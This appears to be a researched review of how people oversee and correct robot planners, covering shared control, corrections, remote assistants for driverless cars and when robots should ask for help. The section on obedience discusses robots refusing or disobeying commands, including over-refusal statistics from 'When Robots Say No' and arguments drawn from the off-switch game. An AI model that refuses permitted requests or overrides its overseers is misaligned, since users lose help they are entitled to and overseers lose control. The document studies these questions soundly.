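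People finished faster and gave less input with the policy method, but they felt more in control with blending and preferred it. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had linked satisfaction to speed, even when people gave up some control. One user complained that the policy method "did things that I was not expecting", while another came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. The later version of the paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), suggests that more training or an explanation might have changed people's preferences.

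Blending is common in robotic wheelchairs. In a preliminary study for *CoNav Chair* (2025), shared control produced a path without collisions, while users made mistakes in manual mode and the autonomous mode left too little clearance. Shared control and full autonomy both did significantly better than manual driving on one measure, but did not differ significantly from each other. The participants were new to wheelchairs, so manual driving was probably harder for them than for everyday wheelchair users.

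### Showing the inferred goal

If a robot infers the wrong goal, its user may feel the arm pulling away without knowing why. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested whether showing the inferred goal would help. In June 2026 they reported an experiment in which 25 people used a joystick to control a robot arm that blended in its own movements. Participants put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling from a more cluttered table. They tried six versions of the system:

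- direct control, with no help from the robot;
- shared control, with no information about the inferred goal;
- shared control with a box around the inferred object on a screen;
- shared control with boxes around all the candidates, each with a confidence score;
- shared control with a voice naming the inferred object whenever it changed;
- shared control with a voice giving confidence scores for the likeliest objects.

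The robot inferred goals and blended commands the same way in every version with shared control. All four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time in which the robot inferred the right goal. They also reduced how often the inferred goal changed, which the researchers used as a measure of corrective input. This measure is indirect, because the inferred goal could change without a deliberate correction. But the result makes sense, since someone who can see that the robot has picked the right bottle has no reason to steer more forcefully towards it.

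Showing more information did not significantly improve coordination, and people's preferences depended on the task:

| Preferred version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 24% | 48% |
| All boxes with scores | 52% | 16% |
| Either voice version | 12% | 24% |
| Shared control without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Direct control | 4% | 8% |

One participant liked seeing the scores while shelving but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers". Trust rose significantly only with the single box in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. The participants came from a university campus, and Belsare and colleagues say the designs still need testing with people who have motor impairments.

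### Learning from a push

Most robots that people can safely push treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. If it is carrying coffee over a laptop, the person has to keep pushing it away. Bajcsy and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the robot should treat the push as evidence that its cost function is wrong. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, developed the method further:

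1. The robot plans a path with its current cost weights.
2. The person pushes it.
3. The program bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping the start and goal fixed. It takes the result as the path the person wanted.
4. It compares the two paths and adjusts the weights.
5. It plans a new path with the new weights.

For a planner that minimizes cost, the adjustment is

new weight = old weight + α × (amount on planned path − amount on corrected path)

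where "amount" means how much of some feature the path contains, and α sets how far one correction can move the weight. If the corrected path contains less of something, the planner will try harder to avoid it.

The earlier choice between route A (6 cells, 3 of them steep) and route B (8 flat cells) shows how this works. Suppose two of A's cells also lie beside a wall, and none of B's do. The planner starts with a weight of 0.5 for steep cells and nothing for walls, so it picks A. The user pushes the robot onto route B. With α at 0.1, the weights change as follows:

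| Feature | Planned route A | Corrected route B | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep cells | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cells beside a wall | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Route A's penalty is now 6 + 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 8.8, so the planner chooses B. It will also avoid other steep ground without another push.

In the first user study, ten people corrected a robot arm that was tilting a cup, carrying it too high or moving it over a laptop. They used significantly less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from their corrections than when it sprang back. They rated the learning arm's understanding of the task at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other arm, but did not find it any more predictable. The researchers had chosen the correct path and shown it to the participants, so the study tested whether people could teach the robot a preference they had been given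 rather than one of their own.

### How one push can be misread

The user in the example may care only about the slope, but the planner has also learned to avoid walls. It would now assign a cost of 12 to a flat 10-cell route that runs beside a wall all the way, so it would take an 11-cell detour instead.

To reduce such mistakes, Losey and colleagues also tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, that feature is steepness, so the wall weight would correctly stay at zero. But if four of A's cells had been beside the wall, the planner would have raised only the wall weight, to 0.4. Route A's cost would then be 9.1 and the planner would switch to B, so the correction would seem to have worked. But the robot would climb again on the next slope with no wall nearby.

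Twelve people compared the two versions in a second study. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, this method prevented accidental changes to the angle but learned the height less accurately. People felt they had to undo fewer mistakes with it, although they did not push significantly less.

Neither version can learn about something missing from its list of features, such as mud that the map doesn't show. Bobu and colleagues proposed giving less weight to a correction that the robot's current model explains poorly. This would limit how much a misread push distorts what the robot learns, but the mud would still be missing from its list.

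Interpreting each push separately can also be misleading. A person may lift an arm over an obstacle and then lower it again, but the lift alone would suggest that they want the arm high throughout the movement. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore proposes learning from the whole series of pushes. The size of a push is ambiguous too. The model in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes that people weigh a better path against the effort of pushing, so a small push may come from someone who cares a good deal but is tired.

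### Do people correct good robots differently?

People's corrections may also depend on how well the robot has done so far. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm at any time.

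The researchers divided participants into six groups of ten. Half of the groups had a weak robot, whose planned motions would succeed in 25% of attempts, and half had a strong one, with a rate of 75%. The arm moved efficiently, legibly (making its goal clear early) or misleadingly (first heading towards the wrong holes). The robot followed a script and everyone received the full bonus, but participants believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded.

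The table shows the published averages:

| Measure | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Uncorrected attempts that were planned failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Path remaining at the first correction, efficient motion | 5% | 14% |
| Path remaining at the first correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |

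The researchers expected people to trust a robot that moved well and wait longer before correcting it. Instead, people corrected the robot earlier when it moved efficiently or legibly. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard than a poor one, which they give the benefit of the doubt. Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary, but with only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect.

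However, the first and third rows of the table can't both be right. The weak robot had 48 planned failures per person, so if people missed 11.3% of them, about five went uncorrected. Nearly 16 successes also went uncorrected, so failures would make up about a quarter of all uncorrected attempts, not the reported 4.1%. For the strong robot, the same calculation gives about 1%, not 7.1%. The figures fit almost perfectly if the two row labels are swapped. People would then have missed 4.1% of the weak robot's failures and 7.1% of the strong robot's, which would reverse one of the paper's main findings.

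The figures for unnecessary corrections may have a similar problem. The timing results don't depend on these labels, so they are better evidence that people treat the two robots differently. They are still less certain than they look, because the analysis treated repeated corrections by the same person as independent.

### What does it mean when nobody intervenes?

Learning systems often treat the absence of a correction as approval. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model this more carefully. In their model, people compare the value of what they would do with the value of what they expect the robot to do, and intervene if the gain seems worth the effort:

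chance of intervening = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

Here c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. Suppose a person's own action would be better than the robot's by 2. If c is 1, they intervene with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If the controls are awkward and c is 3, the probability falls to 16%, even though the robot's action is no better. The probability is also 16% if c is 1 but the person wrongly expects the robot to do as well as they would.

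In a study with ten people and a robot arm, the model predicted interventions better than either a neural network or a rule that always predicted no intervention. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume people know roughly what the robot will do, and that the model accounts only for the current moment, whereas people may wait to see whether a mistake becomes serious.

People often seem to wait before correcting a robot. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people in the shape-placing task and found that many came very late. Its model predicted corrections better when it used several features of the motion, such as direction and consistency, than when it used only the path's efficiency. The timing of a push also helped to infer its goal before the person had finished pushing, except when the analysis included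 the very latest corrections. If people commonly wait until the end, a robot can infer little about whether they approve from the lack of a correction halfway along.

The robot's failure rate also affects how likely an uncorrected motion is to be a failure. Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of failures and never corrects a good motion. With a robot that fails 25 times in 100, the supervisor leaves 75 good motions and 2.5 bad ones alone, so about 3% of uncorrected motions are failures. With a robot that fails 75 times in 100, an equally careful supervisor leaves 23% failures among the uncorrected motions. Wang and colleagues advise designers to be more sceptical of missing corrections when the robot is competent, but they base this on the doubtful figures in their paper. It is probably safer to be more sceptical when the robot fails often, unless people watch a good robot much less closely.

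### Should a robot always obey a correction?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) use a self-driving car as an example. The car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident. They prove that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that correctly models their preferences can do better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying.

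But the robot's model may be wrong. Suppose a user orders a robot to take a flat 8-cell route instead of a flat 6-cell one because the shorter route is muddy. If the planner considers only length and steepness, it will rate the longer route worse no matter how much weight it gives steepness, so a robot that follows its own estimate would refuse a sensible order. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made robots more obedient, but they still did better than robots that always obeyed.

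The researchers suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how many its model can explain. If the model often can't explain them, the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually learn when to disobey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) makes a related case for letting people stop a robot. If the robot is unsure whether its action is good and the person is reasonably sensible, the person's decision to switch it off is useful information. This argument is weaker when the person can't see the danger. If a driver is running a red light, a robot guide dog should not walk into the road, even if its blind owner says "go". *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models such situations and finds that an assistant that knows the hazards can prevent harm even if no safe path to the goal exists.

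Refusals also have drawbacks. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compared simulated robots that received risky commands. A robot that always complied had an unsafe rate of 70%, compared with 26% for one that refused when the estimated risk was high. A trained robot reduced the rate to 0.5%, but it refused almost twice as often as the risk-based one, and a smaller share of its refusals were justified (78% compared with 91%). A wheelchair that refused this often could leave its user stranded.

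Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should give reasons for refusing and that the person should be able to overrule some refusals but not others. People can accept a risk to themselves, but cannot force the machine to endanger others nearby. Yet they also say that the guide dog's owner should have no choice at the crossing, where the danger is to the owner. One way to resolve this inconsistency is to let people accept a risk only if they understand it. A wheelchair user who can see a steep ramp may reasonably insist on taking it, but the guide dog's owner has not knowingly accepted the danger of a car they can't see.

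## How do remote assistants guide driverless cars, and how has this failed?

When a driverless taxi's software can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The car should refuse dangerous advice, just as a guide dog should refuse an unsafe command to cross. In one of the two best-documented failures, a car acted on an assistant's wrong answer. In the other, so many cars requested help at once that some sat waiting at intersections.

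### From a question to an answer

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and the other six companies sent letters of their own. The most detailed came from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet. Waymo's reply describes a request roughly as follows:

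1. The automated driving system (ADS) meets an ambiguous scene and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. The request goes to a free assistant who is qualified to handle that type of question.
3. The ADS keeps control of the car while it waits. Most of the time it settles the question itself before an answer arrives.
4. Otherwise, the assistant answers the question or suggests a path. The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".
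5. The ADS uses the advice or rejects it, and the assistant becomes free for another car.

In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space. The assistant then proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

Motional's reply gives the example of a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. The car stops, asks for help and proposes a plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage. The car checks its surroundings again before it moves, and stays stopped if something is in the way. If the assistant can't solve the problem, the car remains in a minimal-risk condition (the safe stopped state a vehicle seeks when it cannot continue), and Motional may send someone to it.

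In both examples, the assistant suggests a path, which the car can compare with what its sensors detect. Assistants also answer questions about the scene, such as whether a road is closed. These answers are harder to check, since the car may have requested help because its sensor data was inconclusive.

### Advice or remote driving?

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates over a video link, so any delay makes the driver react to an old picture. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4.7 metres at 35 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. Delay matters less in remote assistance because the car can still brake and steer by itself.

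Of the seven companies, only Tesla reported that its staff may drive a car remotely. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the automated driving system grants access, and can then drive at up to 10 mph.

Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained assistant could prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

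The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's office. The delays are for sending information one way.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | Reported delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise only | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Advise only, by suggesting or approving driving choices | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
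| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car or, as a last resort, drive it | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | United States | At worst 333 |

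Markey's office criticizes the wide range of delays and singles out Waymo for using assistants overseas. But Waymo's overseas connection is only a tenth of a second slower each way, while a person needs seconds to look at a scene and respond. The total time probably matters more than the connection delay, since a correct answer can be out of date by the time the car acts on it. The most precise figure for the total time in the letters is Waymo's "a matter of seconds".

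The report also objects that Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, about half the total, need a Philippine driving licence but not a US one. Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places they serve and leaves the most complex tasks to its US staff. Local knowledge could well matter for some questions, but an assistant in Michigan made the only mistake that investigators have described in detail.

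### A wrong answer in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. On an undivided road like this one, Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a bus displaying these signals.

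An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

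The car had already responded correctly before it requested help. If the assistant had never replied and the car had kept waiting, it would have obeyed the law.

It is still unclear why the assistant answered "No". Four cars had already driven past the bus, which might have made its signals seem off. The question also combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, so the answer doesn't show which part the assistant got wrong. The assistant may also have selected "No" by accident.

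Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The assistant worked in Michigan, so probably had a licence. A brief delay is also a poor explanation, because the car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The NTSB's account, released on 3 March 2026, was still preliminary in September and gave no probable cause.

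Waymo's software had already made the same mistake without human help. The company described this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly judged that they were in its way, and drove on to clear the road.

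Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, so that moving out of a bus's way no longer took priority over staying stopped for its signals. This fix may not help when a remote assistant wrongly tells the car that there are no active signals, because the car would then not apply the rule.

### Can the software catch a false answer?

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox gave the strongest assurance, saying that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo says that its automated driving system can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

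The criticism is fair if the assurances cover every kind of advice, but the assurances are easier to defend if they cover only paths that would lead to a collision. The lane past the bus may well have been clear, so it would have passed a check for obstacles. The danger was that a child might step into the lane. The car's estimate of that danger depended on whether the bus was loading, so the false answer removed the main reason to wait.

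The software could still compare the answer with its own evidence. Suppose assistants answer this question correctly 99% of the time, whether or not the signals are on. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the signals are on after the assistant has said "No":

| Software's estimate before asking | Chance that the signals are on after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a usually reliable assistant should not always overrule the software. If the software was 90% sure that the signals were on, an 8% chance of illegally passing a loading school bus would remain after the assistant's answer, which is far too high when the car could wait a little longer. A second opinion would help, but less if both assistants saw the same unclear image. In its account, the NTSB doesn't report how sure the software was, or whether the software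 gave its own evidence any weight after the assistant answered.

According to Waymo's recall report, the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This reduces the risk, but a car has little time to brake for a child who appears from behind a large vehicle. A car that stays behind the stop arms doesn't have to rely on braking in time. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, also reports a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, but it still hit her. Education Week (2026) reports that her injuries were minor.

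### How often does the advice go wrong?

All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their cars get help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests was "not material" to understanding its system's performance, because the cars resolve most of them alone. May Mobility argued that the companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead. These are reasons to define the figures carefully. A company could, for example, publish separate counts of requests, answers and changes of path.

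Staffing levels are a poor guide to how often driverless cars request help. Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Together the assistants work about 11,800 hours a week, while the cars make 400,000 paid trips, which allows at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time per trip on average. If an answer takes 15 seconds, the assistants could handle up to seven requests per trip, but they might also spend most of their time waiting and handle only one request in every ten trips.

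Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% in 2026. It credits its cars' improved ability to change lanes and avoid obstacles. But the smaller share doesn't show that the cars need less help overall, since other kinds of request could have increased.

Incident reports can't show how reliable assistants are without the number of successful requests. Five wrong answers to questions about school buses would be alarming out of 500, but much less so out of 500,000. The reports also can't show how well the ADS filters advice. The public might see a single incident whether the ADS refused 99 dangerous suggestions and accepted one, or received only one and accepted it. The companies log these interactions, so they could presumably count refusals, but they would need to review them to find out which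 were justified.

Counts of school-bus violations also combine software errors with human ones. Education Week reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by Waymo cars by late January 2026, some after the recall. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. The update may have failed, or assistants may have given more wrong answers like the one in Austin, and these problems would need different remedies.

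According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. Human drivers are also a poor standard for comparison, since the other five vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street apparently had people at the wheel.

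### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

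Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that some signals failed as early as noon, and that for several hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for help rose far above their usual level, and assistants took longer to respond. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

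A small team of remote assistants can normally serve a large fleet because cars run into trouble at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars ask the same question on the same evening. Suppose 20 assistants take 15 seconds to answer each request, so together they handle 80 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 100, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait two and a half minutes.

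Waymo's two accounts of what a car does while it waits are hard to reconcile. It told Markey that cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers, but it told the regulator that cars at dark signals wait until an assistant has dealt with the request. Both could be true if cars treat different types of request differently. In that case, the overall figure is little help in predicting how a fleet will cope when the requests that do need an answer surge.

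The consequences are also hard to measure. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers moved a car.

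The count overstates the number of cars waiting for assistants, because it includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and Waymo says it can't always tell whether a car needed help. But the 96% figure may make the problem look smaller than it was, because a car that eventually drove on could have blocked an intersection for several minutes first.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first. A remote assistant who handles one car's request and then switches to a car elsewhere may never see the whole jam.

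Waymo now gets an alert when requests from its cars about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This is similar to marking a closed street on a planner's map, because one person enters the information and hundreds of cars can use it.

### When police direct the traffic

Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from the cars and don't watch them for mistakes. If the software misreads a scene but doesn't flag it as uncertain, the assistants may never receive a request.

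This may have happened on California's freeways in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Separately, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

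The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November. In a statement quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, and the company has paused its freeway service in other states too. Waymo points out that the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries.

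Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the patrol officers were running a "traffic break", in which one or more patrol cars put on their lights and weave slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass. This clears a stretch of road ahead, where people may be removing debris. The officers held the Waymo car back, but if it had got through, it could have reached workers who thought the road was empty.

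A traffic break overrides every vehicle behind the patrol cars. The officers have no access to a driverless car's controls, so they depend on its software to recognize what they mean. A planner that detects only a slow vehicle and a gap beside it could reasonably choose to overtake. Human drivers can be confused too. Hogan did not know what a traffic break was when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

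The public accounts don't indicate whether any of these cars requested remote assistance. Better assistants would have made no difference to a car that sent no request. If a car did send one, either the answer was wrong or the car moved before receiving an answer. Waymo and the regulators would need to know which of these happened before they could choose a remedy.

On 20 November Waymo recalled its robotaxis over how they handled closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. The second fault also matters for the power cut, because police had to direct traffic at some San Francisco intersections that evening. A car that has information about a blackout will send fewer requests to remote assistants, which helps keep the queue short. But if it treats a dark signal as an ordinary four-way stop, it could drive through against an officer's directions, a mistake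 that an assistant viewing the intersection might have caught.

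## What should designers do so that people can oversee a planner?

Problems like the backlog of requests in San Francisco depend partly on design choices. Designers have to decide when a robot should consult a person, when the person's command should take effect, what the person can change, and what the robot should do if nobody answers. Experiments offer useful guidance on when to consult people, but very little on what to do when nobody answers.

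### When should a robot consult a person?

The simplest rule is to check with the user at regular intervals. Shaikh and Goodrich, in *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, compared this with two rules that respond to changes in the surroundings. In their simulation, a robot crosses an area with moving enemies, and its user has chosen how much weight to give speed, stealth and safety. The planner keeps computing new paths. The robot stops and offers the user a choice between the old path and a new one:

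- at regular times;
- when the current path no longer matches the user's priorities;
- when the new path is a detour, meaning that it passes an obstacle on a different side.

To detect a mismatch, the program treats the user's priorities and the path's scores as two arrows and measures how closely their directions match. If the user cares equally about speed and stealth, and the path scores 0.8 on both, the similarity is 1. If an enemy moves closer and the stealth score falls to 0.2, the similarity drops to 0.86. But if both scores fell to 0.2, the similarity would still be 1, because the measure compares only the balance between speed and stealth, not how high the scores are. A robot that relied on this rule alone could therefore stay on a path that had become poor for both.

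Fifty people recruited online looked at three still images for each rule. They rated how satisfied they were that the robot had asked for advice and how likely they were to recommend the new path. The table shows averages of the published scores, on a scale from 1 (most favourable) to 5 (least favourable).

| Reason for asking | Satisfaction with being asked | Likelihood of recommending the new path |
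|---|---|---|
| Regular check | 2.93 | 2.82 |
| Mismatch with priorities | 2.07 | 1.95 |
| Detour available | 1.86 | 1.77 |

People liked the regular checks significantly less than either of the other rules, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. The paper's text gives the mismatch rule an overall average of 1.82, but the scores in its table average 2.0.

One of the three regular checks scored 2.04 for satisfaction, nearly as well as the alerts. It came at a moment when people also favoured the new path, so they may like a robot to ask when it has a better path to offer, whatever prompts the question. Participants had no other work to interrupt, and still images can't show how annoying repeated stops would be. The study is reasonable evidence against asking at regular intervals, but it only weakly supports any particular alternative.

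A detour rule could also produce too many requests. When two routes are almost equally good, small changes in the map could make the planner switch back and forth, with a new request each time. Requiring the new route to be better by some margin, such as 10%, would reduce this.

### Learning when help is useful

A robot can also learn from past missions when asking for help is likely to be useful. In a November 2026 study, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. Participants could place waypoints to get the robot out of trouble, but they also had to check the labels on objects it had detected, so they couldn't watch its route all the time.

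Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it sent an alert if it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. In the third, a learned policy decided when to send an alert. The researchers had trained it on data from 134 simulated missions to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person intervened. The training rewarded alerts that led to progress and penalized unnecessary ones.

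| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | None | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload rating (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy did significantly better than the alternatives on every measure in the table except recovery time. People's trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the sessions, and they rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful.

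This is the best evidence available on when to consult people, because it involved a real robot, a competing task and a measurable result. However, the fixed rule was a fairly weak baseline. In simulation, the researchers also tried a simpler rule that requests help when the robot's predicted progress without help is below 0.2 and the predicted benefit of help is above 0.2. With both simulated novices and simulated experts, this rule achieved more than half of the learned policy's improvement in explored area over the fixed rule. A designer might therefore get much of the benefit without the full learning system, but the researchers did not test the simpler rule with people.

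The study also measured progress, not danger. A policy of this kind may not send an alert when a robot is moving quickly towards a hazard, because the robot is making good progress. It also sends fewer alerts when it predicts that help will achieve little, but someone should still be alerted if the robot is blocking a fire exit. Designers would need separate alarms for hazards and for robots that nobody can free from a distance.

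### When should a command take effect?

With a swarm, a large group of simple robots that coordinate with their neighbours, it can be better to wait before giving a command, even though someone who notices a problem will usually want to act at once. Researchers call this benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* that it occurs in a class of linear systems, and developed an algorithm for finding the best time to give a command.

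An example with one robot shows why waiting can help. Suppose the robot's speed in metres per second is always a tenth of its distance in metres from its target. It sets off towards a point 10 metres away, but the user wants it to stop at 4 metres.

| When the new command takes effect | When the robot settles within 10 cm of the new target |
|---|---|
| Immediately | After 37 seconds |
| After 5.1 seconds | After 5.1 seconds |
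| After 20 seconds | After 58 seconds |

An immediate command gives the robot a nearer target, so it slows down. If the user waits, the robot heads for the distant target at a higher speed and passes the 4-metre point after 5.1 seconds, which is the best time to change the command. In a real swarm, the robots start from different places and influence each other, so the best time is much harder to spot.

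*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) examines a different reason to wait. In the study, 21 people steered 40 simulated robots in a search for targets. The direction of each command reached each robot with a random error, which the robots corrected by averaging their headings with their neighbours' every two seconds. A new command brought the errors back, so a user who kept giving commands could prevent the swarm from aligning. This mattered because a target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at the same time.

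In some trials, signals took 10 seconds to travel each way, so people waited 20 seconds to see a command's effect. They gave about 18 commands on average, compared with 28 without the delay, and the robot swarm stayed better connected. But people found only 16.7 targets, compared with 19.9. When the display also predicted where the robots would be, people working with the delay found 18.9, which was not significantly different from the no-delay result.

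Walker and colleagues see "considerable support for neglect benevolence" in these results, which show that fewer commands can help a swarm stay together. But people who gave fewer commands did not find more targets. The delay also made them see the swarm late, so the experiment can't separate the harm of that from the benefit of waiting.

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to approximate the best time to give a swarm input, and that a display showing how far the swarm has settled can help. Automatic limits on an operator's influence may be harder to get right. Ashcraft (2019), in *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction*, developed software to impose such limits. It seemed to work with simulated operators but failed with real ones.

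The evidence for a single robot is only indirect. A single robot has no neighbours to wait for, but it may be partway through a manoeuvre that is dangerous to abandon. So it seems sensible to let it finish a short manoeuvre before it changes route, and to show the user that the command is pending so they don't resend it. An emergency stop is different because someone who presses it has usually decided there is no time to wait.

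### What should the person be able to change?

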